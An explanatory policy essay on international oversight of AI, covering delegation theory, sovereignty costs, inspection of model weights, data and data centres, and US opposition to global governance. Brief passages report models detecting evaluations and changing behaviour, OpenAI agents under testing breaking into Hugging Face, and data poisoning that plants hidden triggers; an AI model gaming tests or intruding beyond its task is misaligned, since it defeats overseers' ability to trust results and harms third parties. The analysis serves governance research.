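# Why states resist international oversight of AI, and which tasks they might delegate

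## What a state gives up when it delegates oversight of AI

Under international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a body created by several states would help check how developers build and use the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a scientific panel that writes reports to an agency that can forbid a training project. Many governments resist because such a body would bring outsiders close to the models, the data and buildings behind them, and military or intelligence uses, all of which states guard. Officials often cite sovereignty, a term that covers several objections, and answering one may not address the others.

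### What there is to oversee

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build these models, are nearly all in the United States and China. Which models count as frontier changes as AI improves, so a rule written around this year's frontier models will not cover next year's unless somebody has authority to update it.

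Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's permission and can usually train away its safeguards. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Training data is the text, code, images and worked examples used to set a model's numerical weights. Much of it comes from the public internet. Laboratories protect the data they selected, bought or made themselves, because a competitor who saw it would learn a good deal about how to build a similar model. Data for government versions may be classified.

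AI models are trained and used in data centres. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw hundreds of megawatts, which makes them hard to hide, so many oversight proposals begin with them. One data centre may serve a laboratory, a bank and a defence ministry at the same time.

Assessing the science, testing a model, inspecting a data centre and licensing a training run are separate oversight functions, so a state can delegate one and keep the rest.

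### What counts as delegation

Under the definition in *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008), states delegate when at least two of them give an international body the authority to decide something or to act. A promise alone does not qualify. If ten states promise not to train models above a certain size, they have not delegated anything until they also let an international body, for example, count their chips, interpret the promise or rule on a breach. Leaders at a Group of Seven summit may agree on a great deal and still delegate little or nothing, because they have given the group no authority in advance. A declaration at the end of an AI summit is not a delegation for the same reason.

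The definition covers even the authority to give non-binding advice, and authority granted to a council on which the state itself sits. By this definition, even the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council delegate some authority, since they have given the Council the power to authorise uses of force that would otherwise be illegal.

Bradley and Kelley sort the authority that states grant into eight types. The AI cases in the last column are illustrations.

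| Type of authority | Existing example | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | The Security Council issues binding resolutions | A council caps the size of training runs by majority vote |
| Adjudicative | The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal decides disputes | A panel rules on whether a state broke the cap |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Chemical weapons inspectors enter a state's territory | Inspectors check what a data centre is running |
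| Regulatory | World Trade Organization (WTO) members adopt binding interpretations by a three-fourths vote | A technical board updates the definition of a frontier model |
| Agenda-setting | The International Labour Organization obliges members to put its conventions before their own authorities | Member governments must put a proposed safety rule before their legislatures |
| Research and advice | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses existing research | A scientific panel reports on what models can do |
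| Policy implementation | The World Bank spends money on agreed projects | An agency runs a shared testing laboratory |
| Redelegation | The World Health Organization subcontracts work to private groups | The agency hires national institutes to test models |

Delegation in this broad sense is common. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used a large data set from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, maintain that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare and that states carefully limit the ones they make. These findings are compatible because Koremenos counted grants of any kind, while Guzman and Landsidle asked how often a government gives up the final decision.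 Proposals for AI oversight therefore have plenty of precedent for delegating some task, but very little for delegating the decision that matters most.

### What makes a delegation larger or smaller

For Bradley and Kelley the size of a grant depends on its legal effect and on how independent the body is.

Legal effect depends on whether a body's output binds the state and whether anyone can enforce it. The Security Council has strong legal effect because it can back a binding resolution with sanctions or force. WTO rulings are also binding, but the winning party has to enforce them, and may threaten its own sanctions to do so. The International Court of Justice has weaker legal effect than either. Its judgments in disputes between states are binding, but it has no direct means of enforcing them, and as of 2008 the Security Council had never enforced one.

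Non-binding findings and standards can still put pressure on a government. In 2006 the committee that monitors the Convention against Torture called on the United States to close its detention facility at Guantanamo Bay, and its comment drew wide attention even though it had no power to order the closure. Voluntary standards can also gain legal force later. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies created, publishes food standards that no state has to follow. A WTO agreement then made them the default rules, so a state that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence. The European Union lost a dispute over hormone-treated beef on this point. A government that agrees to a voluntary standard for testing AI models therefore has reason to ask which later agreement might refer to it.

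An international body's independence from its members depends on details that negotiators can adjust one at a time. A precise mandate leaves the body less room than a vague one. The Security Council's power is so wide partly because the Council itself decides what counts as a "threat to the peace", which is the condition for using that power. Requiring consensus protects each member from decisions it opposes, while majority voting removes that protection. Under the Landmines Convention, for example, a majority of the parties present and voting can send a fact-finding mission to a state, which must then, within some limits, open its installations. Members can also put pressure on a body by withholding money, as the United States did with its United Nations dues in the 1990s to force reform. A body can also be more independent of some states than of others. The United States, for instance,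 has strong controls over the World Bank that most other members lack.

Delegated oversight can also be hard to leave. The United States left the dispute-settlement protocol of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in 2005 with little difficulty, because the protocol stood alone. When a delegation is tied to other arrangements, leaving is much harder than the agreement's text suggests. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) predicts this effect for a semiconductor supply-chain framework with no binding treaty behind it, because contributions to a $250 million fund create budget expectations, training schemes spread American standards, and outsiders risk looking like less reliable partners. This is one commentary's forecast, and no state has yet tested it by leaving. If it is right, a framework's non-binding status would do little to reassure a government worried about being locked in.

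### Sovereignty costs

What a state loses by delegating is called a sovereignty cost. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) distinguishes three degrees of this cost, which Bradley and Kelley quote. The lowest is an unwanted outcome on a particular issue, as when an international test rates a model dangerous that the government had thought safe. The cost is higher when the state gives up authority over a whole field, such as deciding which training runs may go ahead. It is highest when the delegation encroaches on the state itself. Bradley and Kelley find the highest sovereignty costs in delegations that affect territory or the relation between a state and its citizens, and they consider the costs especially high in security because it concerns the state's survival. Letting an inspector into a data centre that also runs intelligence software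 affects both territory and security.

Two states can give up very different amounts by accepting the same clause. The Dominican Republic and Iran may accept identical duties towards the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only Iran has had the means or the interest to build what those duties restrict. Similarly, a country that could not carry out a very large AI training run gives up almost nothing by accepting a ban on such runs.

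States have some control over how much they give up, because international law can be hard or soft in more than one respect. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions: obligation (how far the rule binds), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (how much authority a third party has over it). A government can accept hard terms on one dimension while keeping others soft. For example, it might sign a binding treaty with an exact limit on training runs but refuse any inspector. Or it might accept regular peer review, in which experts from other states assess its rules against an agreed standard, on condition that their findings bind nobody. Softer arrangements are easier to conclude, and they leave room to learn when nobody knows how burdensome a rule will be in five years, as is usual in AI policy.

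The dimensions also interact, which makes bargaining difficult. If a binding rule is vague and a strong body interprets it, that body can largely decide what the states must do. A precise rule leaves the body less discretion, but precise technical thresholds for AI go out of date quickly and must be revised. States can renegotiate them each time, which is slow, or let the body revise them, which means delegating regulatory authority after all.

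Shaffer and Pollack warn that soft law loses much of its informality when powerful states are in conflict over who benefits. Each state promotes the rules and forums that suit it and uses them against the other's, so everyone bargains over soft rules as though they were binding. Their main case is the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified foods. The United States and China are more likely than not to be in this kind of conflict.

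### Relative gains

A state may refuse a deal that would leave it better off because the deal would help a rival more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, and there is a compact way to write it. Let V be a state's own gain, W the rival's gain, and k the weight the state puts on the gap. The deal is then worth

U = V − k(W − V).

Suppose oversight would bring one state a benefit of 4 and its rival a benefit of 6. For the first state, U is 4 − 2k, which falls below zero when k exceeds 2, even though the state's own benefit is still 4. The value of k may be close to zero between friendly governments, but it could be large between military rivals who expect AI to decide future wars. Increasing both benefits equally would help only up to a point, because the gap of 2 that repels the state would remain.

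### Three objections and one inspector

Arguments about sovereignty already combined several issues a century ago. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) presents the American fight over the League of Nations as a dispute about sovereignty, then separates that dispute into distinct questions, including authority and autonomy. For AI, the useful division is between losing authority, losing secrets and losing position against a rival.

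Under a treaty in which states declare their large training runs, a foreign inspector might visit a data centre to check that a hall of chips is being used as its operator declared.

A state that hosts an inspector may object to her power, including who decided that she could come and what happens if she reports a breach. Lawyers can answer these objections by requiring the state's consent to each visit, confining the inspector to findings of fact, or writing a national-security carve-out, a clause that keeps military, intelligence or classified activity outside the agreement. If the carve-out is self-judging, the state alone decides when it applies. But these limits don't prevent an inspector from remembering what she saw, even if she has no powers.

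A state may also object to what an inspector could see, which is a separate complaint from objecting to her authority. A visit might expose the layout of the chips, the identity of a classified customer or a route to the weights. American law covers part of this risk under "deemed exports", which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if it happens in the United States. The remedy is technical and procedural. Under managed access, the host may cover sensitive items, switch them off or route inspectors around them, provided that the inspectors can still answer their question. A good arrangement might let an inspector leave with only a yes or a no. A "no" could still trigger a binding order to stop the training run, so managed access would not reassure a government whose real worry was authority.

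The host may refuse an inspection even if the inspector has no power to order anything and learns only a yes or no. If the host is ahead, a verified limit on training freezes its lead or lets the rival catch up; if it is behind, the limit may keep it in second place. It may also suspect that while it complies, the rival will train in an undeclared building, and covering the racks does not address that concern. A bargain might help if it included matching duties, simultaneous inspections on both sides, limits that leave neither party much better placed, and verification good enough to find the undeclared building.

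The remedies also conflict with one another. A broad exemption protects the host's authority but gives the rival somewhere to hide a project. Concealing more equipment from inspectors protects secrets but makes their findings less reliable, which matters most to a state that fears being cheated. Reciprocal visits reassure states about their position but put more foreigners in more buildings. A designer who treats loss of sovereignty as a single quantity to minimise is likely to reduce one kind of loss by increasing another without noticing.

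### Delegation as a use of sovereignty

Defenders of international bodies often reply that a state uses its sovereignty when it delegates. Bradley and Kelley think the phrase "sovereignty cost" can mislead because the capacity to make binding agreements, including agreements that delegate, is one of the recognised legal attributes of a sovereign state. Hathaway (2008) likewise holds that critics are wrong to assume that delegation almost always harms sovereignty, and she stresses the role of the state's own consent.

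A state cannot by itself control what crosses its borders, whether pollution, disease or the effects of an AI model trained abroad. Delegating may give it some control over these things, because the other parties accept the same inspectors. A monitoring body also makes each side's promise more credible, because violations are harder to hide. Bradley and Kelley observe that the gains can be proportionately large in fields such as security, where states find cooperation hardest.

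Consent goes quite far toward answering the complaint that delegation takes away a state's authority, at least while the consent is real and the state can leave. But one government's consent binds its successors, and a weak state may consent because a strong one left it little choice. Consent does much less to protect secrets, since a state that freely agrees to an inspection can lose its model weights just as thoroughly as one that was forced. The promised control over other states depends on whether the checks work on them too, and a government that fears its rival will look at that first.

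Delegation can also be worthwhile when the stakes are lower. States delegate postal cooperation and air-traffic rules with little resistance, and Bradley and Kelley point out that the net benefit of such grants can be particularly large because states give up so little. Some AI oversight functions may be similar, which is a reason to weigh each one separately before asking a government to accept a whole agency.

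## What inspectors would need to see, and what it could reveal

The access inspectors need depends on the question they have to answer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three questions: where a country's AI chips are, whether a known set of chips is carrying out a large training run, and whether the results of a model test are genuine. Counting chips requires a visit and some cameras. Ruling out a large training run may require some knowledge of the code, and authenticating a test requires some access to the model itself. Many of the technical tools that could reduce this access still needed years of development in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart propose physical inspection as a substitute. A state that wants verification soon would therefore have to admit more people to more places than a state that can wait.

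### Model weights

Few oversight questions require an inspector to take away a copy of the weights. She may need to confirm that the model she is testing is the one the laboratory has deployed, or to study its internal workings for behaviour that ordinary questioning misses. She can do both on the laboratory's own machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, notes that even inside laboratories most uses do not require free access to read the full weights. A short fingerprint computed from the file would be enough to confirm a model's identity, although a matching fingerprint can't rule out a better model somewhere else.

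An inspector who gets this close could still steal the file, or help somebody else to. Take a model of one trillion parameters at one byte each. The file is 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about two hours and thirteen minutes. At two bytes per parameter the copy takes about four and a half hours, which still fits within a one-day visit.

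A laboratory can slow a thief down by capping the data that leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Ten gigabytes is one per cent of the example model. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them very effective and easy to live with, while others thought them useless against thieves and harmful to customers. A cap should be easier to apply to inspection than to commercial service, because a yes-or-no finding is a single bit and even a long written report is usually far smaller than a gigabyte. But it would have to cover drives carried out of the building as well as data sent over cables.

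A single leak is permanent because every copy of a model works as well as the original and the owner has no way to find them all. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

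Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, compares the theft of model weights to the theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015. The records only held information about American capability, whereas model weights are the capability itself. A stolen model loses value as its developer trains better ones, but this matters little if the model could already do serious harm when it leaked.

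Testing a model by question and answer gives inspectors less access than the model file would, but it still carries risk. With enough answers, a rival can train an imitation of the model. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model's abilities. An agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as access to the file.

None of this applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. China has embraced such open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A state that publishes its weights takes no further risk by letting inspectors examine them, though it may still have unpublished models, training methods and data centres to protect.

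### How well laboratories protect weights

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels (SL) for model weights, based on which attackers each level should usually stop. The last column lists measures that would affect a visiting inspector.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that bear on inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logs of access to sensitive material |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Guards at data centres; restricted and logged visits |
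| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Sweeps for unauthorised devices; access to weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | No personal devices near the weights; output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone; storage on a completely isolated network |

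RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best intelligence services. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and an international team of ten would increase it substantially.

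RAND lists 38 routes to theft, including hiring or bribing an insider and using access that the organisation itself approved, which is how an inspector would enter. The equipment can be as simple as a $180 USB cable, which RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

It is hard to say how much security has improved since then. In *Security*, an undated talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4, but stressed that nobody states this publicly. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force trying to turn the highest level into a standard companies can adopt.

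Incidents in 2026 suggest that outsiders could still break into AI companies' systems. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes how three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the company's main code store. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps model weights out of that store. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached internal Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral claimed to have taken weights.

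Governments have mostly announced security priorities. Kurosaki lists an American AI Action Plan that calls for protecting AI from theft, a June 2026 executive order on defending AI systems, and a British plan that describes computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". These documents show how much the two governments value the assets, but not what level of security any laboratory has reached.

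Inspectors may add little risk from a rival whose intelligence service can already get into the laboratories. They are much more likely to add risk from a state that could never break into an SL3 laboratory but could get one of its nationals hired as an inspector. If laboratories approach SL5, visitors will account for more of the remaining risk. RAND says most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a host might never learn whether an inspection had led to a loss.

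### Training data and methods

An inspector might need to see training data and code to check that a laboratory trained what it declared. One way to do this, described by Scher and Thiergart, is to bring the code and data to a data centre that both sides trust, repeat part of the declared work there, and compare the results. An agreement might also require inspectors to check whether a model learned from particular dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens.

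Inspectors could learn how to build a better model during an inspection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is about how to protect methods, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Researchers keep methods in code, documents and their own heads, and some methods take only a few sentences to explain. A cap on outgoing data would block a one-terabyte file, but it would not stop an inspector from leaving with a method learned from a diagram on a screen.

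A stolen model is useful at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone without these could still sell it or pass it on. The risk therefore depends partly on whether an inspector's home country has a frontier laboratory that could use the method immediately, since an inspector from elsewhere would need a buyer.

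An inspector who learns a secret method can't unlearn it, but the advantage it gives is temporary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a secret method that halved the computing needed for training would put its owner about eight months ahead of everyone else. This is an average, and some methods keep their value for weeks and others for years.

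Criminal cases show that AI secrets can leak by ordinary means. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology on behalf of China, The Indian Express reported. In October prosecutors brought charges alleging that an OpenAI engineer had used or tried to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A recorder in that room could pick up methods without any access to the weights, and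 inspectors would spend much of their time in similar rooms.

Knowledge of the data also enables sabotage. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have spent as little as $60 to corrupt parts of the web-based datasets used to train major models. Corrupted data can give a model behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. An inspector who learned which public websites a laboratory relied on would know where to plant such data. The laboratory might never notice the behaviour, and if it did, it might have to retrain the model to remove it.

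Inspectors can answer many questions without seeing the data. A limit on the size of training runs concerns the amount of computing, so a record of chip use may be enough if inspectors can trust it. To check for dangerous material, they could submit a list of items and receive only the number of matches. They could also interview staff, which Scher and Thiergart expect to work for a wide range of claims. But an engineer explaining why a training run broke no rules may well reveal how it worked.

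### Data centres and chips

Inspectors visit data centres to learn where the chips are and what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Both measures could begin at once, without new technology.

An inspector who counts chips also sees their type, how much room is left for more, and how the operator has connected them, which partly reflects how the laboratory trains its models. Labels and separate cages may identify customers, and the position of guards, cables and power feeds would help someone planning a theft or an attack. The host can make some of this information out of date by changing guard routines or moving a customer. But moving a power feed is expensive, and a rival's knowledge of a site's capacity stays accurate until the site is rebuilt.

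If an agreement banned large training runs, a violator would probably split the work among many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could then matter. Inspectors would have to enter many more buildings, including some whose operators have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Some forms of access to chips are weaker. A chip could report its rough location, provided its owner can't tamper with it. Operators could also allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside, so that the group can answer users' questions but can't usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and monitoring but not access to the code, which makes it one of the better options for a state worried about revealing its methods.

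### What a rival can already see from outside

Defenders of inspection sometimes argue that this secrecy is excessive because rivals already know a lot about large data centres. Satellites can photograph buildings, cooling equipment and substations. Power records, where public, show roughly how much electricity a site uses, and planning and company filings may name the owner and the intended capacity.

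An outsider can roughly estimate how many chips a site holds from its power use. Suppose records show a site drawing 150 megawatts, and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.5 kilowatts. The site could then hold about 100,000 chips. If each chip actually needs between 1 and 2 kilowatts, the site could hold between 75,000 and 150,000. An inspector could count the chips exactly, but the result would seldom change a rival's view of who is ahead.

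The objection that rivals already have this information is much weaker for what happens inside a data center. A satellite can't show whether 100,000 chips are training one model or serving a bank. Scher and Thiergart think power use would probably be a difficult way to tell if a state is trying to hide the answer. They think temporary access to the code would make it more feasible, but that access could again expose the developer's methods. An agreement that limits training depends on knowing what the chips are doing, so the information inspectors most need is largely what rivals don't yet have.

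A state reveals little by letting inspectors confirm the existence and approximate size of a building that anyone can photograph. It reveals more if it publishes few power records and filings, because rivals then know less before the visit. Photographs and public records do not remove the need for inspection, however. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and they would rather track chips from the few factories that make them.

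### Test results

An overseer can use tests to learn whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether the developer's safeguards hold. The results can help an attacker even if testers only use the model on the laboratory's premises and never access its weights. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, an attacker who sees the result learns which model to steal or misuse and which systems to try first. The full test record is more dangerous, since it may contain the steps that worked.

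According to The Indian Express, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A detailed log of such an intrusion would have been almost a set of instructions for repeating it until the victim had closed the security gaps.

The owners of a vulnerable system can often reduce the harm from a leaked result by repairing the system, and the developer can do so by restricting the model. Both take time, and an attacker who reads the report on the same day as the owners may act first. A result may also show a rival how far ahead or behind it is, and these fixes can't undo that.

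Publishing findings in general terms avoids much of this. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published findings on how quickly models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was growing. Publishing a trend like this warns defenders without naming a target. An international body could do the same, or report only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold and send the details to those who can fix the problem. Other states would then have to take more on trust, because a result is hard to check without the details.

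Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that knows them in advance can train its model to answer them well. Both sides therefore have reason to restrict what the other sees. Models can also distort the results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points to work showing that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and he argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. If he is right, a state could accept the greatest risk to its secrets by granting full access and still get doubtful results. A state could therefore reasonably refuse full access for a routine test, but this does not justify refusing the test itself.

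### Classified uses

Inspectors can answer most oversight questions without knowing what a military or intelligence agency does with AI. The main exception is an agreement that bans a particular use, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons. Under a limit on training, inspectors need to know whether a classified data hall could conceal a forbidden training run, but not what else the agency does there.

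Even a brief look could reveal more than the customer's name. A sudden rise in activity could reveal the timing of an operation. Anyone who read the questions an agency asked the model might learn what it was looking for and whom it was watching. The secrets may also belong to several states. Kurosaki describes a trial that Britain hosted in April 2023 under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Australia and the United States, in which the three countries connected their drones and retrained AI models during flight. An inspector who saw such a project's training data would see material from all three, so one country's consent would not be enough.

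An intelligence agency can change its plans after a leak, but rivals will still know about any capability that was revealed, and exposed informants may be in danger. This is why states ask for exemptions for intelligence work first.

Inspectors may be able to learn what they need without seeing what a facility's chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which an operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too small for a violation. Suppose that a state keeps 30,000 chips in a classified hall and each can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁹. If the agreement limits a training run to 10²⁷ operations, the hall would have to run at full speed for about 386 days to exceed the limit. Inspectors could rule that out by recounting the chips and asking for a short shutdown each year. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the hall could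 exceed it in 39 days, and counting the chips wouldn't be enough to rule out a violation. The calculation also assumes that the hall isn't sharing the work with chips elsewhere, so inspectors would need some control over its outside connections.

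## What the United States refuses, and on what grounds

Many of the frontier models and data centres that inspectors would need to see belong to American companies, so a body that the United States refused to join could check only some of them. Since 2025 the American government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI at international meetings. Its officials give several reasons, most of which are stronger objections to a global regulator than to, say, a shared testing standard.

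### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had drafted. That December the United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Biden administration wanted to lead the UN's discussion of AI, but it had not offered to delegate oversight, and neither step gave an international body authority over an American laboratory.

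After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States began to oppose much of the discussion as well. In February it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House complained that many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. In September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

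Kratsios (2026) gave his fullest explanation in New Delhi in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He described joining international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. He offered "real AI sovereignty" instead, by which he meant that a country should adopt the best technology available, much of it American, and run it within its own borders while building up its own companies.

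The United States then took its case to the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, which it chaired in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official had said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Days later, ministers meeting in North Carolina endorsed non-binding principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that every member had agreed, including China and Russia, and that the principles called on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

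In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. They also support voluntary cooperation and international standards. They favour existing rules for each sector and want new regulation to fill gaps, but they don't rule out creating a new body for that purpose. A government could therefore endorse the principles and still propose an oversight body, whatever Washington had wanted the text to say.

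Trump took a harder line at the General Assembly on 22 September, when he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also asked for official documents to use the word "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

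The heads of two American laboratories spoke at the same session and asked for more cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing safety incidents (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, better verification, international incident reporting, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Most of these requests would not require a body that could give orders to American companies. Before the Assembly opened, more than 20 mostly European countries had gone further and urged binding safety measures. The United States and China did not join them (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

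G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Qazinform's *U.S. puts economic growth at center of G20 talks* (2026), and as of early December it was unclear whether they would adopt the ministers' principles unchanged. The midterm elections of 3 November had brought no clear sign of a softer policy on AI, and the new Congress would not sit until January. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be central to its presidency.

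### Who answers to American voters

Kratsios told the Council that Americans' own representatives would legislate and regulate for them, and that other countries should do the same. Americans couldn't vote out an international board that regulated AI badly, as they can Congress. If each state had one vote on that board, countries without frontier laboratories could easily outvote the few that have them. These are good reasons to refuse a body that makes binding decisions by majority vote, but poor reasons to refuse one that only advises, because Congress could ignore its advice.

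The argument also assumes that elected representatives make the decisions. In September 2026 the White House was relying on voluntary pre-release testing and had no mandatory rules, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. That leaves many decisions to companies. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco" could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them.

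Several American critics accept that national authorities should decide but complain that they have not done so. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to join a federal evaluation programme before deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in June 2026. Under his proposal, as summarised in Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), outside assessors would test models above a set amount of computing, and the government could block or reverse a deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei's ideas went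 far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Accountability to American voters also leaves out most of the people who use American AI. Kratsios said in Delhi that a billion people use the leading American platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. His answer is that their own governments can regulate AI at home. That works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Delhi, but not for a model that helps somebody in another country make a pathogen. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, the American newsletter Nonzero's reply to Kratsios's 2025 speech, objects that he never explained how guarding sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic or a cyberattack that began abroad.

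### Constitutional limits

American negotiators would have to deal with the Constitution, which Kratsios did not mention in Delhi. It gives federal legislative power to Congress, and one objection from critics of international delegation is that Congress and the president cannot pass this power on to a body that no American elected or appointed.

American courts have avoided ruling directly on that argument by denying international decisions automatic effect in domestic law. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) concerned decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, made after the United States ratified it. A federal appeals court declined to treat those decisions as law that American courts could enforce. The judges thought that doing so would raise serious constitutional doubts about delegation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the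 Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not, by itself, enforceable federal law.

Suppose an AI body lowered its limit on training runs by majority vote. The new limit might bind the United States under international law, but after these two cases American companies could probably ignore it until Congress, or an agency with authority from Congress, adopted it. This protects American lawmakers' authority, but it also means other states could not count on an American promise to accept the body's future decisions.

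The other objection is that the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A treaty cannot remove that protection, so foreign inspectors would generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter an American data centre.

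The United States has already solved this problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the 1998 law that implements the treaty, officials first ask the site's owner for consent and, if the owner refuses, apply to a judge for a warrant. Routine inspections need only an administrative warrant, while a challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects a violation, needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Congress could write the same procedure into a law on data centres.

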